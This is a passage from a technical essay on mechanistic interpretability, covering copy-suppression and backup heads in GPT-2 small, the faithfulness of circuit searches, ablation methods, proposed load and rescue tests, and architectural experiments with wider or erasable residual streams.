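Attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small provides a more detailed example of suppressed copying. Earlier studies found that it lowers the score of the correct answer in certain tasks, which made it look harmful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the head on ordinary text and found that it suppresses predictions that earlier components have copied from the context.

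For example, earlier components predict "love" as the next word after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely. In the task where the head looked harmful, the copied word was the right answer.

The head's weights show how general this behaviour is. In a simplified setting where the model predicts one token, the head attends most strongly to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most in 84.7% of cases.

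To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from its output. They kept contributions only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own score. They then compared the predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence $D$:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{only copy suppression kept})}{D(\text{direct effect of the head removed})} = 76.9\%$$

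This share is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, where gains and losses cancel, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change at each token. The same procedure also preserves more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a high share is not specific to copy suppression. The weights and the examples are better evidence of what the head does.

Most of L10H7's effect on the loss comes from lowering logits directly. The head improves predictions on average, but it worsens them on almost as many tokens as it improves them. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 small from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident. The head corrects other components' mistakes without helping those components work better, so it isn't housekeeping in the sense used here. An analyst could still mistake it for a component that raises the loss, especially after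 testing it on one narrow task.

### Why would training produce a head that undoes other heads' work?

McDougall and colleagues discuss three possible origins. One is overconfidence. Raising the score of a token that is already very likely lowers the loss only a little if the token is correct, but raises it a lot if it isn't. Another is that earlier heads copy too readily. A word that has occurred once is more likely to occur again, so copying usually helps, and a later head can correct the cases where it doesn't.

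The third explanation applies only to models such as GPT-2 and OPT, in which the current token's initial vector raises that token's own score. A suppressing head could have formed to oppose this. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices to look up tokens and to score them, so opposing this effect can't be the only cause.

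In GPT-2 small, they also measured the harm done by one kind of leftover content, the current token's initial vector. Subtracting it from the stream just after the first MLP lowered the average loss from 3.047 to 3.044, so later components don't fully compensate for it, though the harm is tiny. Some of the improvement may come from the final normalisation, since the subtraction also changes the length of the stream vector.

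*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines how suppression develops during training in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John", the name that has already occurred twice.

Early in training, all three models preferred the repeated name. At step 2,000, the smallest one chose the correct name in 32% of cases, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period. Accuracy also fell below 50% in nine other training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

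By this time, some heads were already copying the repeated name into the prediction. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name. In the smallest model, this raised the correct name's logit by 0.80 relative to the wrong one. The head that contributes most to suppressing the repeated name in the finished model was still almost inactive:

| Smallest model | Step 2,000 | Step 3,000 | End of training |
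|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the second mention of the repeated name | 0.9% | 85% | 93% |
| Direct contribution to that name's score | −0.03 | −1.34 | −6.22 |

They then copied this head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences in the smallest model, 68% in the middle one and 41% in the largest. The rest of the early model could therefore use a suppressing head before the model had learned one.

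The order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to excessive copying. Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to have shown this, because the training data could also determine the order. One could test the idea by changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes with it.

The heads in Pythia may also differ from L10H7. In this task they make the wrong name less likely, whereas L10H7 makes the right name less likely because earlier heads have copied it. The Pythia heads might be responding to the repetition rather than to a copied prediction.

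The copying heads make one task worse while the model as a whole improves. They may well help on ordinary text, where copying is often useful, in which case training keeps them because the benefit outweighs the harm. Testing such a head only on the task it makes worse would be misleading about its effect on the training loss.

### Repair without a spare part

Suppression can make a network look as if it repairs damage. Suppose one head copies a token and raises its score by 4, and a later head responds by lowering the score by 1.5. If we ablate the first head, the second has nothing to suppress, so the score falls by 2.5 rather than 4. The network appears to have repaired 1.5 of the damage, although no component has taken over the copying.

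McDougall and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the correct name in sentences like those above. They compared how much each later component contributed to the right answer before and after ablating all three heads. L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer accounted for 39% of the compensation, almost entirely because they suppressed the name less. Rushing and Nanda found a related effect in some MLP neurons, which normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is missing.

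The two suppressing heads can also stand in for each other. If L10H7 doesn't lower the score of a copied token, the head in the last layer detects the prediction and lowers the score instead. But that head does this whenever an earlier component copies a token, so it need not have developed as a backup.

Rushing and Nanda found that part of the apparent repair comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 8, of which one head contributes 2, and ablating that head reduces the length of the final residual stream from 10 to 9. Normalisation then multiplies the remaining contributions by 10/9. The logit becomes 6 × 10/9, or about 6.7, so a third of the lost 2 has returned. A third is roughly the highest average they measured.

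### Backup heads

Some heads change what they contribute when others are ablated. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name and found that other heads began to copy it instead. These backup heads contribute much less in the intact model.

McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name when a copying head has written it to the residual stream. Without the copying head, they attend to the name more and raise its score. Suppressing heads instead attend more to a name when an earlier head has copied it.

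McDougall and colleagues took the signal that backup heads receive and removed the direction that raises the name's score. Most of the heads hardly changed their contribution, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that they detect whether the stream already predicts the name. Something else in the copying heads' output must therefore suppress them. It could be a learned signal that another head has already copied the name, or a side effect of how the heads share directions.

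Self-repair can arise without dropout, which switches off units at random during training. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which also trained without it. Dropout might still strengthen backup heads in models that trained with it, such as GPT-2, because a network with spare components should cope better when some units are switched off.

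Backup heads could arise without dropout if later heads add whatever the prediction still lacks. Rushing and Nanda consider a similar idea, that each layer refines the prediction it receives. If the usual copying heads fail on some ordinary sentences, a later head that does the copying instead lowers the training loss. Ablating the usual heads creates the same situation artificially, and the later head responds in the same way. On this account, the backup is useful in normal operation, but its average benefit may be too small to notice.

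This would also explain why backup heads contribute little when they aren't needed. Once the correct name is very likely, raising its score further reduces the loss only slightly, and would increase the loss more on sentences where that name is wrong. The explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that the backup heads in GPT-2 small help on natural text where the main heads fail, so their benefit to the intact model is unknown.

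### Not every circuit seems to have a backup

A recent search for a backup found nothing comparable. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, a person is more likely after "The victim was examined by the", and a thing is more likely after "The victim was blinded by the".

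For each model, they ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on this choice, then looked for the smallest set that could restore at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This took 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Removing only the top 20 connections destroyed over 90% of the effect in every model, whereas removing other groups of 20 did much less damage.

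Punzo and colleagues then removed either the most important connections or the whole circuit and repeated the search in what was left. They found no strong backup circuit in any of the models. This suggests that backups aren't a general feature of language models, or at least that some computations depend on a few connections that have no ready substitute.

But the result doesn't rule out backups for individual components. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers, so cutting it probably deprives any backup of that information too. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the backup heads can take over because they still receive the names when the usual copying heads are missing. Removing a whole circuit may also remove its backups, because a search for important connections can include them in the circuit.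 A closer comparison would ablate a few of the later MLPs that turn the information about the verb into a preference for a person or a thing, and leave the earlier connections intact.

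## How can such a role be identified without a direct loss signal?

Most circuit searches look for the smallest set of components that can still perform a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. A circuit can pass this test without including the components that suppress interference, because the ablation also removes the interference they suppress.

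### Why small circuits leave housekeeping out

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Their circuits consist of nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and single channels through which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search learns which nodes to keep by minimising

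$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the price of a node. It replaces each deleted node with its average activation over the training data. At the same task loss, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

In the stale vector example from the first section, removing the eraser alone raises the squared error by 0.36. If the task doesn't need what the vector carried, removing both the eraser and the component that wrote the vector does not increase the error, and it makes the circuit smaller. A search with this objective therefore drops both, although the eraser still matters in the intact model, where the other component keeps writing the vector.

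Confidence neurons pose a similar problem. After pruning, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the logits to fit the task, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. This adjustment could replace a node that only regulates confidence. They also check that ablating the circuit in the otherwise intact model severely damages performance, but this check can't reveal nodes that the search wrongly left out.

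*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) looked for such nodes in two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori ranked nodes by how much ablating them individually raised the task loss in the intact model, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the pruned circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. The missing nodes were often active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they keep activations within their usual range, much like a constant bias, but nobody seems to have tested this.

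Some of the nodes that pruning drops contribute to the right answer rather than managing capacity or interference. Pruning also shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can then replace many that each contributed a little. When Drori held the normalising factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger.

A commenter on Drori's post proposes a stricter search, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate to raise the loss as much as possible. In the stale vector example, the adversary would leave the writer in place and ablate the eraser. Adding the eraser to the circuit prevents this damage. If the adversary then ablates the writer instead, the eraser has nothing to remove and writes nothing. The commenter reports using adversarial ablation to decompose a model's weights, but using it to find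 housekeeping is only a possibility so far.

### How an ablation can create the damage it measures

The effect of ablating an eraser depends heavily on the choice of replacement. The table shows the average squared error that each kind of ablation adds in the stale vector example, depending on how often the vector appears.

| Inputs with the stale vector | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
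|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0071 |

If the vector is always there, the eraser's output is constant. Zero ablation then makes the eraser look essential, while mean and resample ablation make it look useless. If the vector appears on only some inputs, resample ablation creates errors, because the eraser's output from another text can remove a vector that isn't there. In the middle row, mean ablation removes half the vector on every input, so later components always receive an amount that never occurs in the intact model. This causes only a moderate error here, but a component with a sharp threshold could respond unpredictably.

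Gao and colleagues measured a real case of the first kind. One channel of an attention query, the vector that helps determine which tokens a head attends to, hardly varied between inputs. Setting the channel to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats per token, but fixing it at a constant value raised the loss by only 0.000026.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing occurs when the replacement itself misleads them, by resembling the output for a different input or by conflicting with the rest of the stream. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

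$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X \mid A = a),\ M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction and $A$ is the component's output. No constant carries information about the input, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that from optimal ablation must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing the right name, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage in the older measurements therefore came from the replacement values.

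Optimal ablation can still miss a useful component. If a component's function is to supply a constant, the best constant replaces it perfectly and the measured damage is zero. Reporting zero ablation as well is therefore useful, because a large gap between the two results suggests that the component supplies a constant.

One also cannot assume that either common method, zero ablation or mean ablation, errs on the safe side. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation required larger circuits than mean ablation because it disrupted later components more. Drori, by contrast, usually found much smaller circuits with zero ablation than with mean ablation, and concluded that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones.

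### Four tests on a trained model

Four tests together could provide strong evidence of a housekeeping role, though no single measurement identifies one. The table gives the expected results for an eraser.

| Test | Expected result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compare direct and total effect | Little direct effect, but a total effect through later components | Established method |
| Ablate suspected partners together | More damage than the separate ablations add up to, if the partners are redundant | Done for backup heads |
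| Load test | More damage when more competing features are active | Proposal |
| Rescue test | Loss recovers when the experimenter deletes the stale content by hand | Partly done |

The first test needs path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other routes alone. Ordinary patching can't distinguish a direct link from one that runs through a third component, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, use the following steps:

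1. Run the model on the original text and on a changed text, and save the activations.
2. Rerun the original text with one head's output taken from the changed text and all other heads frozen, and record what the receiving component would now read.
3. Run the original text again, replacing only that reading.

If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this measures the head's effect on the logits, excluding paths through other heads. But the procedure doesn't freeze the MLPs, so it counts effects that pass through them as direct. A test for housekeeping should freeze the MLPs too, since they may be the components that benefit.

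*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extends the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. One could use this to block an eraser's effect on a single later component and see whether that component accounts for the damage. The paper mostly averages the absolute changes in loss, because increases and decreases on different inputs can cancel in a signed average. For housekeeping we need both averages, because the absolute one shows that a component affects the predictions, but only the signed one shows that it lowers the training loss.

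Redundancy can hide an eraser from the first test. Suppose a second eraser removes whatever the first has left. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both raises the error by the full 0.36. The excess over the separate effects is

$$\Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B = 0.36 - 0 - 0 = 0.36$$

Testing every pair is impractical because Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which make 523,776 pairs, and an eraser's partner could also be an MLP neuron. It takes less compute to ablate one component and look for later ones whose output changes. McGrath and colleagues did this with whole attention layers and found that, in their examples, usually only one later attention layer changed much. They could not determine whether that layer only compensated for the lost effect on the logits or also replaced features that other layers needed, and said that answering this would require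 multiple ablations.

### The load test

If a component reduces interference, ablating it should do more damage when there is more interference to reduce. Let $u$ be the direction that a later component reads, and let $f_j$ and $a_j(x)$ be the direction and strength of each competing feature. One measure of the load on input $x$ is

$$\text{load}(x) = \sum_j (u \cdot f_j)^2\, a_j(x)^2$$

Suppose each competing feature has strength 1 and an overlap with $u$ of either 0.1 or −0.1, chosen at random. If a component removes all the resulting interference, ablating it adds 0.05 to the average squared error when five competing features are active, 0.2 when 20 are active and nothing when none are. The damage from ablating a component that supplies information should instead depend mainly on whether that information is relevant.

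Finding that an ablation does more damage when more features are active is not enough to show that the ablated component manages capacity. Text with many active features may also be harder to predict, and any ablation might do more damage there. A better test is to add competing features to the residual stream at a given token and compare the damage from the ablation with and without them. The added features should be plausible for that text, or the experiment may only show how the model responds to unrealistic activations.

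Nobody seems to have run this test. The nearest published method, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), measures the effect of ablating a single weight across a large body of text, then automatically generates and scores an explanation of when the weight matters. Load could be one of the explanations scored. In a dense model, the result would depend on how well a sparse autoencoder or another method identified the competing features.

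### The rescue test

The rescue test disables the eraser and then deletes by hand what it would have erased. If erasing was the component's only benefit, the loss should return to its original level. The share of the damage that the deletion repairs is

$$\text{rescue} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ablated, content deleted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

In the stale vector example, ablating the eraser raises the error to 0.36 and subtracting $2v$ by hand brings it back to 0, so the rescue is 100%. The deletion has to happen after the components that use the vector have read it, but before the vector reaches the component it disturbs.

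The vector to delete must come from the writer's output. Copying the eraser's usual output into the stream would restore the eraser, and the loss would recover no matter what the component did. Using the writer's output also separates removing old content from writing new content. Many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze describe do both, and if the benefit comes from the new content, the loss won't recover when the old content is deleted.

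A second version of the test subtracts only the writer's average output. If this repairs all the damage, the eraser was removing a constant and freed almost no room. In GELU-4L, six later heads remove the output of head L0H2. This test would show whether they are removing a constant, which the projection ratio could not show.

Janiak and colleagues ran roughly the first half of the test on L0H2. They stopped the six heads from reading its output, but did not measure how this affected the loss or delete the output by hand.

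Gao and colleagues came closer to the second half of a rescue test, though not with a component that erases. In one of their models, two attention layers write to the same channel of the residual stream, and the second layer seems only to amplify what the first has written. Zero-ablating the second layer's output to that channel raised the loss by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a linear function of the first layer's output raised the loss by only 0.0007. The linear substitute therefore avoided about 83% of the increase, which supports their description of the second layer. A rescue test would make the same kind of comparison using a substitute that erases.

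### Controls

Deleting any vector from the residual stream changes the stream's length, so part of a rescue could come from normalisation. The experimenter should repeat the test with random directions of the same length, and with outputs of other components that are about as long as the writer's. Ablations can also change the stream's length. In the Pythia-160M head where Rushing and Nanda measured this, mean ablation shrank the stream almost as often as zero ablation. Ablating a component should therefore be shown to do more damage than ablating others in the same layer with equally long outputs.

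Drori's experiments show why a circuit search should also be tested on a task where it ought to fail. In the original task, the model predicts "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. Drori changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The search had apparently assembled a solution that the model never used. Feature-finding methods need similar checks. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

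Repeating the search with different random seeds can expose other false results. Drori pruned one model 100 times on a task that required choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The training examples always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of the 77 runs that reached a low loss, many produced circuits that used only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender, whereas the original model was right in 81% of such cases.

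Retraining the whole model from other seeds tests whether the structure depends on the random initialisation. But a structure that recurs across seeds is not necessarily useful, as with interference weights.

### How many tokens does a small effect need?

Suppose that ablating a component raises the loss by 0.00001 nats per token on average, and that the change varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured mean. For it to exclude zero when the measured mean equals the true one, the number of independent tokens must be at least

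$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.05}{0.00001}\right)^2 \approx 96 \text{ million}$$

Even then, an experiment would miss the effect about half the time by chance. Detecting it in 80% of experiments takes about 196 million tokens. Rushing and Nanda used one million tokens for several models. With that many, the interval extends about 0.0001 nats to either side, ten times the size of the effect.

Tokens from the same text are not independent either. If texts are 1,000 tokens long and the changes at any two tokens in a text have a correlation of 0.01, the required number of tokens grows elevenfold, from 96 million to about a billion. Turner and colleagues sometimes needed roughly that many for a single virtual weight.

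Knowing which tokens are affected can greatly reduce the number needed for the ablation. If the whole effect occurs on 1% of tokens, the average effect on those tokens is 0.001 nats. With the same standard deviation as before, about 9,600 of them would be enough. But if nearly all the variation also occurs on those tokens, their standard deviation is about 0.5, and the experiment needs about 960,000 of them. Finding that many requires searching 96 million tokens of ordinary text, although the ablation only has to be run on the texts that contain them.

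The experimenter can use the load test to choose these tokens in advance, but has to fix the selection rule before measuring the loss changes or develop it on separate text. Picking the tokens with the largest increases in loss would make any component appear beneficial, including one that only adds noise.

### What the shape of the loss can add

Unlike ablations, loss-landscape measures examine how the loss responds to many small changes in the weights. The best known is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, from singular learning theory, which studies models where different weights can produce the same output. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above that of the trained network, then for small $\epsilon$, leaving out logarithmic factors,

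$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

A small coefficient means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights around the trained ones.

The two position signals that cancelled in Turner and colleagues' one-layer model illustrate what this could add. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the strengths of the two paths, and suppose the loss is $(c_1 - c_2)^2$. Ablating either path alone raises the loss. But the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss determined both strengths separately, as in $c_1^2 + c_2^2$, these settings would form a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. The lower value shows that the loss fixes only the difference between the two strengths. Detecting this requires varying both strengths together, because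 varying one with the other fixed gives 1/2 for either loss.

The coefficient does not show what a component does. An eraser and a component that supplies information can constrain the loss equally tightly and so have the same coefficient. Small benefits are also hard to detect because the sampling must distinguish changes in loss that small.

Changes in the coefficient during training are no more specific. In toy models of superposition, the coefficient tends to be higher around a clean jump in the number of dimensions the network uses. But many training runs have no clean jump, and the coefficient can drift even more in settings where no superposition forms. A change in the coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has appeared unless direct measurements of the features or the circuit support it.

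### Testing the procedure on planted circuits

All of these tests could give convincing but wrong results. The true circuits in a language model are unknown, but researchers can check the tests on a small network whose circuit is known. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests a method for tracing circuits on such a network, which computes logical functions. The method sometimes replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. This replacement matched the network's behaviour but misrepresented how the network produced it.

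A similar test for housekeeping would plant easily confused structures in separate networks, such as an eraser that removes varying content, an eraser that removes only a constant, two paths that cancel for no benefit, a redundant pair of erasers, and an inert component. Analysts who don't know which network is which would then use the four tests to try to identify each structure. The hand-built networks of Hänni and colleagues already contain layers that only correct errors, so they could serve as positive examples.

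This validation is still a proposal, and success would not guarantee that the procedure works on language models. Planted circuits are likely to be cleaner than trained ones, in which the same neuron may erase one feature and write another. A harder test would be to plant the circuit and then continue training, so that other computations come to share its neurons. The experimenters would have to check that the planted circuit survived, since training might replace it.

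## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Tests on a finished network can show what a component does, but little about why training produced it. An eraser that passes the rescue test might exist because room was scarce, because features interfered, or because weight decay favoured it. Experimenters have to change each condition and retrain the network to find out which one the eraser depends on.

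### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the expected effect of six such changes on a suspected housekeeping structure. An experiment can't separate two explanations that have the same entry in its column.

| Explanation | Wider stream | Denser features | No weight decay | Explicit erase gate | Ablation, then retraining | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeing room | shrinks | grows | stays | shrinks | returns | recurs |
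| Correcting interference | shrinks | grows, then shrinks | stays | may shrink | returns | recurs |
| Regulating other components | stays | stays | stays | may shrink | returns | recurs |
| Redundancy | stays | shrinks | stays | stays | returns only with dropout | recurs |
| Weight economy | stays | stays | shrinks | stays | returns | recurs |
| By-product of overlap | shrinks | shrinks | stays | stays | returns in a new pattern | new pattern |
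| By-product left over from early training | stays | stays | lasts longer | stays | stays away | may recur |
| Direct prediction | stays | stays | stays | may shrink | returns | recurs |

Widening the residual stream gives later components unused directions to write to and lets features overlap less, so erasers, correctors and interference weights should all shrink. The loss can be equally low with or without an eraser that is no longer useful, so this prediction assumes that weight decay or something similar removes it. It also assumes that the number of features stays the same, but a language model can fill a wider stream with more features.

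Making features denser, so that more are active at once, would create more content to clear and more interference to correct. But networks share dimensions only while features are sparse. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) progressively reduced the number of dimensions in transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The networks failed at the task instead of using superposition, probably because these tasks use most features on every input. So beyond some density, little interference is left to correct, although room is still scarce. Spare components also become harder to accommodate when every dimension is in demand.

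Without weight decay, structure that exists to keep weights small loses its advantage, and leftover structure lasts longer. The other explanations predict that the structure stays, but only approximately. For instance, attention sinks became somewhat less common without weight decay in Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models.

An explicit erase gate would give the network a built-in way to delete content. It should replace learned erasers that free room, much as gated attention replaced most attention sinks. It should only partly replace correctors, because it can delete stale content but not features still in use. If the gate changes the length of the stream, it could also take over some regulation. The network could also use the gate to stop the current token from predicting itself, which is direct prediction.

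In an ablation-and-retraining experiment, the experimenter resets a component's weights to small random values and continues training. If enough training remains, structure that lowers the training objective should come back, in the same place or elsewhere, while leftover structure should not. A backup component that helps only when another fails gets no gradient unless failures happen during training, as they do with dropout.

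*New seed.* This is the weakest test, since nearly every explanation predicts that the same role will recur in different components.

Regulation and direct prediction have identical rows, so none of these experiments can separate them. Telling them apart requires comparing direct and total effects. Freeing room and correcting interference are also hard to tell apart, because their predictions differ in only two columns, and there only in degree.

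### Widening the stream

Hyper-connections are the most developed way to widen the residual stream. They replace it with several parallel streams, usually no more than four, which form the rows of a matrix $X_l$. Layer $F_l$ then updates them by the rule

$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,X_l + H_{\text{post}}^\top\, F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,X_l)$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into one input vector for the layer, $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the layer's output over the streams, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the old streams with one another. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains that this adds little computation because attention heads and MLPs keep their original width.

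Hyper-connections are an imperfect test of the capacity explanation. They give the network more storage, but each layer still reads a single vector of the old width, and stale content in the streams it reads can interfere as before. They do let the network leave stale content in a stream that later layers mostly ignore.

The mixing matrix complicates the comparison further because it could shrink old content and so act as an erase gate. The variant called manifold-constrained hyper-connections mostly prevents this by requiring that the mixing weights be nonnegative and that every row and column of the matrix add up to 1. If one stream contains $2v$ and another nothing, mixing them equally leaves $v$ in each, so the total is still $2v$. Mixing can therefore spread stale content but can't remove it from the total. *GHC* (2026) describes a simpler variant in which the streams don't mix, which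 would be the best choice for measuring the effect of extra storage alone.

Widening the residual stream may also affect how the model regulates its length. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the common objection that a single stream grows with depth, so each new update is smaller relative to what is already there. If extra streams change this ratio, components that control the stream's length might change too, even if the single stream had enough room.

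According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers have only begun to examine how trained models use the extra streams. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. At each layer, they set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. On average, this repaired between 58% and 84% of the damage to the predictions, depending on the streams. When restoring either stream of a pair repairs much of the damage, they interpret the two as redundant.

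Restoring one of two ablated streams can repair most of the damage even if the streams aren't redundant. Suppose each stream adds 1 to the same logit, neither can replace the other, and the damage grows with the square of the amount missing from the logit. Ablating both does 4 units of damage and ablating one does 1, so restoring either stream repairs 75% of the damage. The evidence for redundancy would be stronger if ablating a single stream did almost no harm.

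Nobody seems to have compared how much components erase in single-stream and multi-stream models. Peng and colleagues have released their multi-stream model, so the comparison would only need a single-stream model trained on the same data.

### Building in an eraser

To change the stream's reading along some direction from 3 to 1, an ordinary layer has to work out the 3 and write −2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, build this subtraction into the architecture. Each attention layer or MLP chooses a unit direction $k$, and two small branches choose a target value $v$ and a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 2. The stream $x$ then changes by

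$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,(v - k \cdot x)\,k$$

When $\beta = 1$, $v$ replaces the old reading, and when $\beta = 0$, nothing changes. Content perpendicular to $k$ always stays the same. The method also works on a stream with four values per dimension instead of one, so researchers can study widening and erasure together.

Zhang and colleagues trained language models of about 124 million parameters on 49 billion tokens. To isolate the effect of erasure, they also trained versions that can only add, because they lack the term $-\beta\,(k \cdot x)\,k$. The table shows the validation loss. An ordinary transformer reached 2.8543.

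| Stream | Adds only | Erases and adds | Gain from erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per dimension | 2.8608 | 2.8482 | 0.0126 |
| Four values per dimension | 2.8406 | 2.8329 | 0.0077 |

Built-in erasure helped less in the wider stream, as we would expect if erasure frees room or reduces interference. However, the two gains differ by only 0.005, and each figure comes from a single training run. The wider models also had an extra step for processing the token embeddings. Training each model with twenty seeds instead of one would be much more informative.

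The gain in the narrow stream is hard to interpret for another reason. The version that only adds did worse than the ordinary transformer, so about half of the 0.0126 gain makes up for a handicap that the new update rule introduced. Erasing also keeps the stream from growing along directions that layers write to repeatedly, so some of the benefit may come from limiting that growth.

The decisive test of the housekeeping explanation is whether learned erasers disappear when the architecture does the erasing. No published study seems to have tested this, either for this rule or for the two-stream transformer with an erasable scratchpad mentioned in the first section. Counting neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights would not work here, because replacing $k$ by $-k$ reverses what the layer adds but not what it erases. The sign of a neuron's output therefore no longer shows whether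 it removes anything. An experiment would instead have to measure how much of an early component's output remains after each later layer.

### Relieving interference in a network that has already learned

Another approach is to reduce the pressure on features to share neurons partway through training. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) split each hidden neuron into two or four, divided its inputs among the new neurons, and pruned the smallest weights so that the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. They then continued training. Because fewer inputs share each neuron, fewer features interfere with each other.

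In one task, the network had to decide whether at least one of eight groups of four inputs was fully active. With eight neurons, it was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two and dividing its inputs at random raised this to 88.7%, while keeping each group of inputs together raised it to 99.4%. Feature capacity also increased, and across network widths, larger gains in capacity came with larger gains in accuracy. A control in which the new neurons' inputs could overlap generally did worse than the split without overlap, so the extra neurons alone did not explain the full gain.

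On image classification, random splits did about as well as planned ones, so reducing collisions may matter more than the exact assignment of features. But the planned splits relied on groups of inputs estimated from the weights, and Kong and colleagues think the method probably didn't find the true features. Planning clearly helped on the task with known groups, which supports their explanation.

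Kong and colleagues also show why widening a real network may not reduce crowding among its features. With a fixed set of image classes, splitting helped less as the original network got wider. When the number of classes increased along with the width, the gains shrank much less. A larger language model that also learns more features may be just as crowded as a smaller one.

These experiments are good evidence that interference can limit accuracy in small networks, but they don't identify any component that corrects it. In a toy network studied by Elhage and colleagues, one neuron suppresses another's interference. One could split neurons in that network and continue training. If the suppressing neuron exists only because of the interference, it should fade.

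Changing the activation function is a less reliable way to intervene. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added a function that strengthens large activations relative to small ones. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in one family of small image networks and hardly at all in another. They conclude that the first family relies on interference. But the function alters every activation, including useful ones, so the drop could have other causes.

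### Are adversarial attacks a measure of interference?

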